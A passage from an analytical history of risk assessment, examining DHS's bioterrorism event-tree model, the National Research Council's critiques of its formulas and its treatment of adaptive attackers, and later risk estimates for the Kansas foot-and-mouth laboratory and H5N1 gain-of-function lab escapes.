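DHS elicited the probabilities from experts, most of whom worked for Battelle, and also asked intelligence analysts about the attackers' choices. Asking about the choice of agent separately at every point where it arose would have taken 896 questions, so DHS asked once about each agent and used a rule to fill in the branches. Alan Washburn, an operations researcher whom the Council invited to comment, thought the rule could distort the answers, because the overall probabilities in the tree need not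 match those the experts had given (*Review of BTRA Modeling*, 2008).

Suppose an expert thinks that attackers are equally likely to choose agent A or agent B, but B can be used against only one of two equally likely targets. The rule assigns each agent a 50% probability at that target and assigns A 100% at the other. A's overall probability is then 75% rather than the expert's 50%. This matters because the choice of agent strongly affected the results. According to the National Research Council, three of the 28 agents together accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection.

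Separate models estimated how many people would die in each scenario. They covered the spread of an agent through outdoor air, buildings, food and water; the spread of contagious diseases between people; and the effect of medical treatment.

To combine the two parts, the analysts took one agent at a time and assumed the attackers had chosen it. A Monte Carlo simulation drew a value for every branch probability, multiplied the probabilities along each path, and weighted the path's deaths by the result. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people, so one that killed 20,000 would add 0.000002 expected deaths to the agent's total. The simulation repeated this calculation 500 times for each agent, and the analysts then weighted the results by the probability that attackers would choose that agent.

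The main result was a chart ranking the 28 agents, with the average risk of each and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. DHS had divided every figure by the total risk of all the agents, so the averages added up to 1 and the chart did not show expected deaths.

The Council's most fundamental objection was that terrorists make choices and adapt. DHS replied that its experts had taken this into account. But the Council also found faults in the calculation that would have mattered even in an assessment of machine failures.

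### The number of attacks

Stage 16 allowed for a group that succeeded once and kept attacking until someone stopped it. If each further attack succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 + s + s² + s³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − s). The 2006 report instead gave the formula 1 + s/(1 + s)². When the Council's committee objected, Battelle supplied 1 + s/(1 − s)², which was also wrong:

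| Chance that each further attack succeeds | Correct number of attacks | 2006 formula | Replacement formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.25 | 91 |

The first formula can be shown to be wrong without any data. If every further attack were certain to succeed, the attacks would never stop, but the formula still gives an expected number of 1.25. This error carries over to the risk estimate because expected deaths are multiplied by the number of attacks. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, the first formula makes the risk eight times too low and the second makes it nine times too high.

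In its reply, DHS (2008) accepted that the formula was wrong but called it a typographical error that had no effect on the published results. The number of attacks multiplied the risk of every agent, so it cancelled out when the analysts divided by the total. DHS added that the error would have changed the absolute risk by only a factor of two. That factor would correspond to a success probability of about 60%, which is compatible with the Council's figure of 90% because the Council had used it only as an illustration.

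The cancellation is exact only if the multiplier is the same for every agent. In the model, the chance of repeat attacks depended on how often the group attacked and not directly on the agent, so the multiplier probably had little effect on the ranking. However, groups that attacked at different rates could have preferred different targets and agents.

Even the correct formula gives only an average. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. If analysts model ten such attacks by multiplying the outcomes of one by ten, they get a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 90% chance of none. If they treat the ten attacks as independent, the average is still 1,000 deaths, but there is a 65% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and almost no chance of 10,000. Washburn could not tell from the documentation which of these the analysts had assumed.

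The Council also doubted that ten attacks would be alike. After the first one, the police, the public and the attackers would all behave differently, so most of the probabilities in the tree would need revision. The Council advised DHS to drop repeat attacks from the model.

### Distributions where averages would do

For each branch, the experts gave an average probability and a range. The analysts turned these into a distribution, and the computer drew a probability from it in each of the 500 runs. The Council showed that using the averages alone would have given the same expected deaths and the same overall probability of any given number of deaths.

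Suppose an expert thinks that the police stop either 10% or 30% of groups at some stage, and considers the two figures equally likely. The chance that they stop the next group is 20%, the same as if the expert had just said 20%. DHS could have asked for single probabilities and spared its experts thousands of difficult judgements, since most people find it hard enough to give one probability without also describing their uncertainty about it.

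Averaging the probabilities first can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example of two backup generators, it made blackouts look too rare because the same unknown failure rate applied to both machines. Washburn explained that the BTRA did not have this problem because no probability appeared twice on the same path and the computer drew the probabilities at different stages independently.

But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose nobody knows how good the authorities are at catching such groups, and a group's chance of getting past them is equally likely to be 10% or 90% at each of the four stages where they might intervene. If the computer draws a value separately for each stage, about 6% of groups get past all four on average. If the authorities are equally good or bad at every stage, so the same value applies to all four, the average is 33%. The Council was right that the distributions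 added nothing to the averages in Battelle's model, but a more realistic model might have needed them.

DHS defended the distributions because they showed how uncertain the ranking of the 28 agents was. Without them, it argued, leaders would have taken the ranking as firm. It also said that solving the tree took only minutes, so simplifying it would save little computing time.

The ranges on the chart reflected the experts' doubts about the branch probabilities but not chance variation in the outcome. If the experts had been certain of every probability, each range would have shrunk to a point, even for a disease that might infect a handful of people or start an epidemic. Washburn thought this made the ranges too narrow, especially for contagious diseases. The model also left out uncertainty about the death estimates, because including it would have required too much processing.

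### More detail than data

For contagious diseases, the analysts used an SEIR model, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Equations describe how people move from one group to the next. To solve them, the analyst must know how many people each patient infects, how long infected people take to become contagious, and how soon vaccination or isolation begins.

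Small errors in these numbers grow as the disease spreads. If each patient infects 1.5 others, the tenth round of infection produces about 58 new cases, compared with 1,024 if each infects two. The National Research Council found very little clinical evidence for many of the agents on the list and said that the data did not support the model's level of detail for any of them. Adding detail without enough data can make the answer worse, because experts have to guess more numbers and how they are related. It also makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Even for smallpox, which has good historical data, leading modellers disagreed for years about how well different responses would work because they made different assumptions about when patients become contagious and how quickly health authorities would act.

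DHS replied that the Council had reviewed the wrong model. The Council's criticism drew on comments from an epidemiologist who had attended part of a briefing about plans for the 2008 edition. In 2006, DHS had used the SEIR model for only the six contagious agents and a different model for the other 22, including anthrax. For those six, it took the SEIR inputs from more than 2,800 articles, and government health experts checked them.

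Five members of the committee nevertheless repeated the criticism in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), writing that there were too few data to support the SEIR models even for anthrax. If DHS's account is correct, this objection applies more to the plans for 2008 than to the assessment the committee was asked to review. But the number of articles does not show that there were enough data for the six contagious agents, because a large literature may still contain few measurements of how a disease would spread through a modern city after an attack.

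### Risk without units

The Council also objected to normalization, which divides each agent's risk by the total. In its example, putting a cheap, reliable detector in every building, together with prompt sheltering and quarantine, would cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level, but the numbers in the assessment would stay the same.

With three agents, the arithmetic looks like this (the figures are invented):

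| Agent | Expected deaths now | Normalized risk now | Normalized risk if all three fall to a third | Normalized risk if only A falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The fourth column does not show that the programme saves 667 lives. In the last column, B and C seem to have become more dangerous, although nothing about them has changed. A decision-maker also cannot tell from these figures whether bioterrorism kills 1,000 people a year on average or one person a century, or how much it would be worth spending to prevent it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, likewise complained that the assessment did not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

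Ranking agents one by one can also undervalue measures that work against several agents at once. Suppose one agent accounts for 30% of the risk and ten others for 4% each. Halving the risk from the top agent removes 15% of the total, while halving the risk from the ten others removes 20%. Someone working down the list would probably choose the first option. Washburn noted that most contagious diseases ranked low individually, which made measures against all of them look less attractive than they were.

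DHS said that White House officials had asked for relative risk and were satisfied with it. It also said that it had explained the calculation to the committee, and that one committee member had helped design an improved version for 2008. DHS said it could restore the original units at the "push of a button". That ability is a fair answer to the charge that normalization had ruined the analysis, but it does not help readers who received only the normalized chart.

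The Council's advice was also somewhat inconsistent. It wanted DHS to report absolute risk, but it recommended removing Stage 1, the frequency of attacks. Without a frequency, the model could estimate the harm from an attack but not the expected harm per year.

### The verdict

The Council recommended that nobody use the assessment "as a basis for decision making" until DHS had corrected the faults. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive weapons, and said an independent panel should oversee the corrections. In its interim report, published in early 2007, the committee had found the methodology "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it changed its mind after receiving the full 2006 report. DHS answered that the chairman and another member had received copies months before the interim report came out.

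DHS also cited a simpler analysis it had run alongside the event tree, which scored the agents against several criteria and confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is some evidence that the ranking did not depend on the details of the tree, though two analyses for the same department may share the same mistakes.

The mathematical errors seem to have affected the ranking less than the verdict suggests. The effect of the wrong formula largely cancelled out, and the unnecessary distributions did not change the averages. But HSPD-10 had called for guidance on spending, which required more than a ranking. Outsiders cannot settle the remaining disputes because the assessment is classified. Washburn concluded that the method was not yet as rigorous as the directive required, but he called the report "a remarkable accomplishment" in the time available.

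### Later editions and their use

DHS corrected the formula for the 2008 edition and added agricultural, environmental and indirect economic damage. It kept a relative, unitless measure of risk. It also planned to cover more agents, including engineered ones, although the Council had asked for a simpler model. Parnell and colleagues said none of the changes would have altered the committee's findings.

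The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also changed how it consulted other agencies. It had shown the 2006 edition to the Department of Health and Human Services, which decides what drugs and vaccines the country needs for biological attacks, only after drafting it. *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that DHS had since set up working groups in which experts from several agencies met every one to three months to examine the models and comment on drafts. But the arrangement depended on personal relationships because DHS had no written procedures.

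A second presidential directive had ordered DHS in 2007 to combine biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in one assessment. The department therefore extended the programme despite the Council's advice, and by 2011 it had produced seven terrorism risk assessments of various kinds.

The auditors also looked at how officials used the results. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments, including narrower studies of particular weapons. The assessments had directly informed two of 12 plans for responding to attacks. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but could not document how. Planners had not used them for the remaining three, and the officials for two of those did not know the assessments existed.

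The auditors also examined seven programmes for detecting or responding to attacks. Only BioWatch, a network that tests the air for biological agents, had drawn directly on the assessments. DHS had used the ranking to confirm that the existing network could generally detect the highest-ranked agents. Officials said that the assessments had partly informed five other programmes, but again could not document this for three of them.

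GAO recommended written rules on when officials should consult the assessments, and DHS agreed. In April 2016, however, DHS put the rules on hold indefinitely while it developed a new tool. It had identified 102 of its programmes that could affect the risk of such attacks and was trying to estimate how much each could reduce that risk, which was close to what the Council had asked for eight years earlier. The work was still at an early stage, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

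DHS did regularly use the assessment to choose research. GAO's *Biodefense* (2017), which reviewed the 2010 and 2016 editions, describes how DHS looked for facts about an agent that were very uncertain and strongly affected the estimated harm. The department's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, planned experiments to fill those gaps, and DHS added the results to the model. By 2017 it had updated the data on eight agents in this way. A government web page archived in December 2020 still listed the assessment as one of four on terrorism that presidential directives required DHS to produce.

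## Can a probability be put on an attacker's choice? 2007 to 2023

The Council's most fundamental objection was to how the BTRA represented attackers, which was harder for DHS to fix than an incorrect formula or missing units on a chart. In August 2006, a Battelle analyst told the Council's committee that moving event trees from nuclear accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply. The committee disagreed, first in its interim report of 2007 and more strongly in 2008. Unlike a pump, a terrorist may read the safety report and change plans in response. The National Research Council wrote that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an attacker will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

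In the BTRA, experts supplied the probability of an attacker's choice as an input. The Council objected to relying on expert judgement alone for attackers' decisions, because terrorists watch the defences and look for weaknesses. An estimate of what they will choose can therefore go out of date as soon as the government acts on it.

### What a fixed choice hides

Suppose an attacker can use method A, which kills 1,000 people if it succeeds, or method B, which kills 800. Each succeeds half the time, so A causes 500 expected deaths and B causes 400. Experts put the chance that the attacker chooses A at 70%. The expected deaths from an attack are then:

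0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 400 = 470

The government buys a defence that cuts A's chance of success from 50% to 10%, which lowers A's expected deaths from 500 to 100. If the analyst still assumes a 70% chance that the attacker chooses A and a 30% chance of B, total expected deaths fall from 470 to 190, and the defence appears to save 280 lives. But an attacker who always chooses the deadlier option would have used A before the purchase and will use B after it. Expected deaths then fall only from 500 to 400, so the defence saves 100 lives.

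The mistake can also change which defence looks best. Suppose that the same money could instead reduce the success of both methods to 30%, or buy a treatment that saves half the victims of either:

| Purchase | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | Total if the choice stays at 70/30 | Total if the attacker takes the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 400 | 470 | 500 |
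| Protection against A | 100 | 400 | 190 | 400 |
| Protection split between A and B | 300 | 240 | 282 | 300 |
| Treatment for either | 250 | 200 | 235 | 250 |

Protection against A is the best of the three purchases if the attacker's choice is fixed, but the worst if the attacker adapts. The error from treating that choice as fixed is largest for the defence that leaves an obvious way round it, unlike the uniform errors that defenders of reactor PRAs had in mind.

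### Three ways to calculate the choice

The Council, which is part of the National Academies, presented its alternatives in a chapter of the 2008 report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, proposed the one closest to the BTRA. His decision model kept the event tree but changed how it handled the attackers' choices. Starting from the end of the tree, the software would compare the expected damage from each option, keep the highest value, and carry it back to the previous decision. Events outside the attackers' control, such as the police finding them, would still have probabilities. After the government protects against A, the model compares 100 deaths from A with 400 from B and selects B.

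To use this model, analysts must decide what the attackers are trying to maximise, which could be deaths, economic damage or some weighted mixture. They also need to know how the attackers see the obstacles, because the tree describes the attack from the attackers' point of view.

Gerald Brown, another committee member, and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California offered a second method. They had built military models in which the United States was the attacker, and after 2001 they reversed the roles. Their model has three levels. The government buys a set of defences, d, within its budget. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack, a. The government then responds with the best measure, m, that its earlier purchases allow. The problem is to find:

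min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

In the table, the government would buy the treatment. The worst attack would then cause 250 deaths, down from 500 without a response. With the other two purchases, the worst attack would cause 300 or 400 deaths.

This calculation assumes that the attackers can see the defences and want exactly the damage the government wants to avoid. The committee thought investments on this scale were impossible to hide. It cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that the group wanted to do as much damage as possible. It added that the defender would do better against groups with different aims.

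That is true of the maximum damage, but the cautious purchase can still be the wrong one. If the attackers know only method A and will use it whatever the government does, protection against A would leave 100 expected deaths, compared with 250 for the treatment.

The third method, game theory, also works when neither side sees the other's choice. Suppose the government can secretly protect against either A or B, and protection cuts the chosen method's success rate to 10%. If the government always protects against A, the attacker will learn to use B, so the government does better to be unpredictable. If it protects against A with probability p, A causes 500 − 400p expected deaths and B causes 80 + 320p. These are equal when p is about 58%. By the same reasoning, the attacker chooses A 44% of the time and B 56%. Expected deaths are then 267, and neither side can do better by changing only its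 own odds.

The 44% is calculated from the death tolls and success rates rather than supplied by an expert. But analysts need to know what each outcome is worth to each side, and the result is a good prediction only if the attackers see the game in much the same way as the analysts do. The version in the Council's report also varied the expected consequences at random to allow for uncertain outcomes. It could not yet be used to choose among portfolios of defences, and the committee did not know how long a realistic problem would take to compute.

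The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defence. This is a relatively inexpensive way to find attacks that analysts have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide a budget. The National Academies chapter acknowledged that perhaps none of the three models would be enough alone and recommended exploring them "in addition to" event trees.

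### The department's defence

DHS replied that its probabilities already accounted for the attackers' intelligence. Intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their estimates, and they had some evidence of what real groups did. When DHS explained this to the committee in February 2007, one member, Stephen Pollock, agreed that an analyst could combine all of this into a single probability. The committee's draft nevertheless stated that the BTRA did not consider intelligent adversaries. The published report says only that the BTRA did not "properly model" them.

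The reply answers the charge that DHS treated terrorists like the weather, but it does not address the effect of a new defence. A 70% probability that an attacker chooses method A may account for a clever attacker's response to today's defences and still be wrong after the government changes them. The BTRA estimated risk for the conditions expected from 2006 to 2010, when the government was also supposed to act on the results.

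Barry Ezell, an army analyst, and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who directed a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, addressed this problem in a note that DHS commissioned. They argued that every probability, whether about a machine or a terrorist, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They therefore said analysts should start from existing defences and motives, and estimate the probabilities again when the defences change. For example, they expected equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to deter terrorists from using such missiles at all.

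In 2010, Ezell and von Winterfeldt developed the argument in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, with three co-authors who included Steve Bennett, the BTRA's programme manager. As a first measure of risk, they used the expected harm:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Re-estimating the probabilities works in the example. After the government protects against A, experts might lower their estimate of the chance that the attacker chooses A from 70% to 10%. The expected deaths are then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 400 = 370, close to the 400 for an attacker who always chooses the deadlier option. An event tree with these probabilities would no longer favour protection against A.

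To estimate the probabilities of attackers' choices, experts have to imagine how attackers would respond to every purchase the government might make. Ten optional measures give 1,024 possible combinations, and each may need its own set of probabilities. A decision model can calculate the response to each combination, but the results depend on assumptions about the attackers' aims.

Experts often do not need an exact figure. The treatment leaves at most 250 expected deaths whatever the attacker does. Protection against A can do better only if the attacker would still choose A more than half the time after seeing the protection. Experts who disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 40% can therefore agree to buy the treatment. Ezell and von Winterfeldt also thought that comparisons between attacks were easier to judge than absolute probabilities. Many experts would say that a terrorist attack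 with radioactive material was more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, even if they could not put a number on either.

DHS also had good reason to doubt the alternatives. The decision model and the three-level model both assumed that terrorists knew which early choices would eventually cause the most harm. A biological attack has many steps, and their combined effect is hard to foresee. Even the US government, after years of work on such models, could not always predict the consequences. DHS argued that the models needed data on how terrorists perceived the consequences, and that no such data existed. It also doubted that anyone could reduce a terrorist group's aims to a single quantity.

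Suppose the attackers wrongly believe that B would kill 80 people instead of 800. They would then expect 40 deaths from B and 100 from A, even after the government has protected against A, so they would still use A. Expected deaths would fall to 100. A model that used the true death tolls instead of the attackers' beliefs would predict that they switch to B and cause 400 expected deaths, which might lead the government to reject protection against A even though it is the better purchase.

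Ezell and von Winterfeldt polled seven specialists to show that they supported event trees. Garrick, Paté-Cornell and three others agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to supplement it with other methods. Their view was also close to that of the Council, which had recommended using other models in addition to event trees. The poll is weak evidence for the BTRA, because its questions were about the methods in general and some of the specialists were not familiar with the assessment. Several of them had also written studies that the note cited in PRA's favour.

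Paté-Cornell's earlier paper with Seth Guikema, *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (2002), fits neither camp neatly. It combined PRA with a model of the terrorists' decision, so that an attack became more likely the more attractive it was to them. Under a simple rule of this kind, the probability of each attack is proportional to its expected deaths. In the example, the attacker would choose A 56% of the time before the government protects against it and 20% afterwards, and expected deaths would fall from 456 to 340. The attacker adapts without always choosing the best attack, but the analyst has to defend the rule that links attractiveness to probability, and there is little evidence to test it.

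### When the attacker knows more

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox rejected the claim that probabilities for terrorists depend on current knowledge in the same way that probabilities for machines do. Brown was the committee member who had worked on the three-level model, and Louis Anthony Cox was a risk consultant in Denver.

They began with attackers who learn the results of the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by probability. Attackers who expect strong defences against the top two, and think the bottom two unlikely to work, will choose the third. Their response to the ranking makes it wrong. If attackers instead choose whichever attack is rated most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even a randomly generated one. These examples apply less directly to the BTRA, which was secret, although attackers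 can infer some of a government's priorities from the defences it builds.

In their next example, the attackers never see the analysis. An attack that succeeds kills a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. An analyst predicts that the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to succeed, and recommends heavy protection against it. If the attacker does choose B, this saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for light protection against both.

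Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. Otherwise the attacker switches to A. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives, but light protection against both now saves:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Every success probability the analyst used was correct, but the recommendation was wrong because the analyst left out the research whose results the attacker acts on. Brown and Cox accepted that a decision tree could include this research, so the example counts against predicting the attacker's choice from today's information alone.

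Brown and Cox drew a more doubtful conclusion from a case in which the attacker can research both plans. The attacker then gives up 28% of the time, because neither plan would work, and they called this the lowest risk in the example. This case has the fewest attempts but not the fewest deaths, because every attempt succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, the same as when the attacker can research only plan B, compared with 60% when the attacker can do no research.

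Past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox invented a record in which some attackers are better trained than others:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who has only the last row will strengthen the defences against A, which seems about four times as likely to succeed as B. Yet both elite and ordinary attackers do better with B. The total for A is high because elite attackers have mostly used A. If the new defences push everyone to B, and each group keeps its own success rate with B, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%. The defender would have expected it to fall to 11%. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers had not already moved to B; A would need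 some other advantage, such as lower cost.

Ezell replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts obviously considered what terrorists knew, and that toy examples did not show that other methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The second point is logically correct, and it defeats the claim that terrorists and machines pose no fundamentally different problem. But it does not show how often event trees mislead in practice, or that the alternatives do better.

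Brown and Cox also cited evidence from outside their examples, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a Pentagon system for forecasting crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a simple model could come close to the target mainly by predicting that current conditions would continue, although such a model misses the start of every new conflict. The evaluation is a fair warning about accuracy scores for rare events, but Tetlock's result concerns political forecasting in general, not analysts following a particular group.

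Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work tolerably well across all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. They also wanted DHS to put less effort into guessing where terrorists would strike and more into helping vital systems keep working after damage. For a power grid, the important question is whether losing a substation would black out a region, as an accident did in the north-eastern United States in 2003. Extra capacity helps whether the cause is a bomb or a storm, so its value depends less on predicting the attacker's choice. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on such protection, which is difficult without some idea of how often attacks will happen. By the end of their second article, they were arguing that PRA could be useful or useless, depending on how analysts did it.

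### Nuclear terrorism and the 2023 review

In 2019, Congress ordered a study of how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) compared the strengths and limits of event trees, game theory and several other methods. DHS was still using event trees for nuclear terrorism. The committee accepted that analysts could apply PRA to intelligent opponents, but warned that the scenarios were hard to identify and their probabilities hard to estimate. Game theory suited such opponents better in principle, but how much analysts knew about what the opponents "know, want, and have" limited its results.

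The review also described adversarial risk analysis, which combines parts of both approaches. Analysts put probabilities on the opponent's aims, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, then calculate a probability for each action. In the example of methods A and B, suppose analysts think there is a 60% chance that the attacker will notice the new protection against A and switch to B. Otherwise the attacker will use A. The expected deaths are:

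0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 280

The probability of choosing B is now an output, as the Council wanted in 2008, but the 60% used to calculate it is still somebody's judgement. An expert may find it easier to judge whether an attacker will notice a defence than to predict the attack directly, and others can then dispute that judgement separately. The committee thought the method more suitable for a few well-understood opponents, such as North Korea, than for opportunistic terrorists. The method can also require a lot of computing.

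The committee cited a study, Kucik and Paté-Cornell (2012), that modelled the conflict between the Philippine government and a terrorist group on the island of Mindanao. The model, built with advice from the US and Philippine armies, simulated how each side would respond to the other over three years, and the researchers compared the results with what actually happened. The committee did not report how closely the two matched. It thought a similar model of multinational terrorist organisations would be harder to build.

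Nuclear terrorism offers even less evidence for such tests. A National Academies committee concluded that direct evidence was fundamentally lacking and that analysts often had only expert judgement. The committee wanted every model validated before use, but there are too few past cases to do this for most predictions of whether a nuclear attack will occur. It did not repeat the 2008 demand that the attacker's choice be an output of the model. It concluded that different methods suited different purposes, and that comparing the risk under different options might be more useful to decision-makers than estimating the total risk.

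Such a comparison keeps the totals, which the BTRA's normalized ranking does not. In the example, the totals are 400, 300 and 250 deaths after the three purchases. The National Academies noted that analysts generally have to start from an absolute risk to calculate a relative one.

The committee was more confident about narrower questions, especially those about a country's own equipment. Engineers can test how often a radiation detector at a border crossing detects a given level of radiation and how often it raises a false alarm. Those rates can go into an event tree, like a pump's failure rate. But how much the detector reduces the risk of an attack still depends on whether smugglers choose that crossing.

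## Laboratory escapes and engineered pandemics, 2010 to 2020

PRA should suit laboratory accidents better than terrorism, because accidents are unintentional. While DHS was still revising its bioterrorism model, it had to estimate the risk of an accident at a laboratory it wanted to build.

### A laboratory in cattle country

The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility was to replace an ageing animal-disease centre on Plum Island, New York, and to study foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle and pigs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas. The National Research Council's *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors* notes that the site was beside a veterinary college and a 52,200-seat football stadium, and that about 9.5% of American cattle lived within 200 miles. Congress withheld the construction money until DHS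 had assessed the risk of an escape and the Council had reviewed the assessment.

DHS finished its first assessment in June 2010. It considered four ways the virus could escape: through the air, in liquid waste, in solid waste, or on fomites, which are contaminated objects such as clothing. It concluded that human error was the most likely cause of an escape and fomites the most likely route. It described the overall risk as "extremely low" compared with the risk of the disease reaching the country in some other way.

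The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) pointed out that DHS had never estimated that other risk. DHS also had not added up its own figures across all the pathways and years. Together, those figures implied a nearly 70% chance that an escape would infect animals outside the laboratory within the building's 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. That chance is equivalent to about 2.4% a year, since 1 − 0.976⁵⁰ is about 0.7. The expected cost was therefore about $200 million to $1.2 billion a year.

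The Council thought the true risk could be higher still. DHS had left out the animals at the veterinary college and the cleaning of the animal pens, which throws virus into the air. It had also assumed officials could cull between 120 and 720 infected herds a day. The committee's chairman, Ronald Atlas, nevertheless called the assessment "an excellent first step", according to Government Executive's *Panel*.

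Congress ordered DHS to redo the assessment. The second version, completed in February 2012, put the chance of an escape at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year, about 1,100 times lower than the first estimate. In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the National Research Council accepted that more complete building plans might explain part of the drop, but said questionable assumptions had made the estimate too low.

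DHS had improved its method and now used event trees covering 142 events. At each branch the analysts tracked how much virus was left as well as the probability of reaching that point, because even a working filter lets a little through. But the inputs were flawed. In the 2010 assessment, workers without respirators had contributed about half of the 70%. The 2012 assessment assumed that workers would always wear respirators and that these would fail 2.5% of the time. According to the National Research Council, the study DHS cited for that figure described workers after Hurricane Katrina, whose respirators had failed about 75% of the time. DHS also assumed that spilled samples would contain at least 100 times less virus than laboratories commonly handle, and that the staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere.

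Such errors multiply, so if three inputs are each ten times too low, the result is 1,000 times too low. The two assessments differ by about that factor.

DHS also mishandled the uncertainty. It ran the calculation with low, middle and high values and combined the results with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. If an input's distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and its 95th percentile is ten times its middle value, these weights give an average of 1.4 times the middle value, but the true average is 2.7 times.

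The ranking of causes had changed too. The first assessment had blamed mainly human error, but DHS now considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to cause a release than everyday operations. This implied that everyday operations would cause a release only about once in a million years. The Council thought that DHS had underestimated the risk from operations and overestimated the risk from natural hazards. For earthquakes, DHS had used a type of shaking that threatens tall buildings more than low ones, which overstated the hazard by a factor of perhaps 20, and had then ignored the strength of the building. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, DHS's ranking can't be defended in the way that some had defended reactor PRAs, by arguing that a ranking can be right even when the total is wrong.

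The Council concluded that the assessment was still an inadequate basis for judging the risk, but it considered the building plans, which were 65% complete, to be sound.

### From one infection to a pandemic

An escape from the Kansas laboratory would mainly threaten livestock. A larger dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu, which seldom spreads between people. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus might infect a laboratory worker and start one.

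Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that researchers should not do such experiments. Their calculation has three factors:

expected deaths = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

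The first factor came from American records. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had accumulated 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% a year. The rest of the calculation looks roughly like this:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
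| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

The published range was close to this, at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths, according to a summary by Daniel Rozell that Michael Selgelid quotes in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). The range is wide mostly because estimates of the share of infected people who die vary by a factor of 60. The highest estimate of that share is the death rate among confirmed human cases of H5N1, and nobody knows how many mild cases doctors missed.

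Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Edward Sylvester, a science journalist, had made a similar calculation a few months earlier. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) used the same infection records as Lipsitch and Inglesby, so the two pairs agreed on the first factor. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one.

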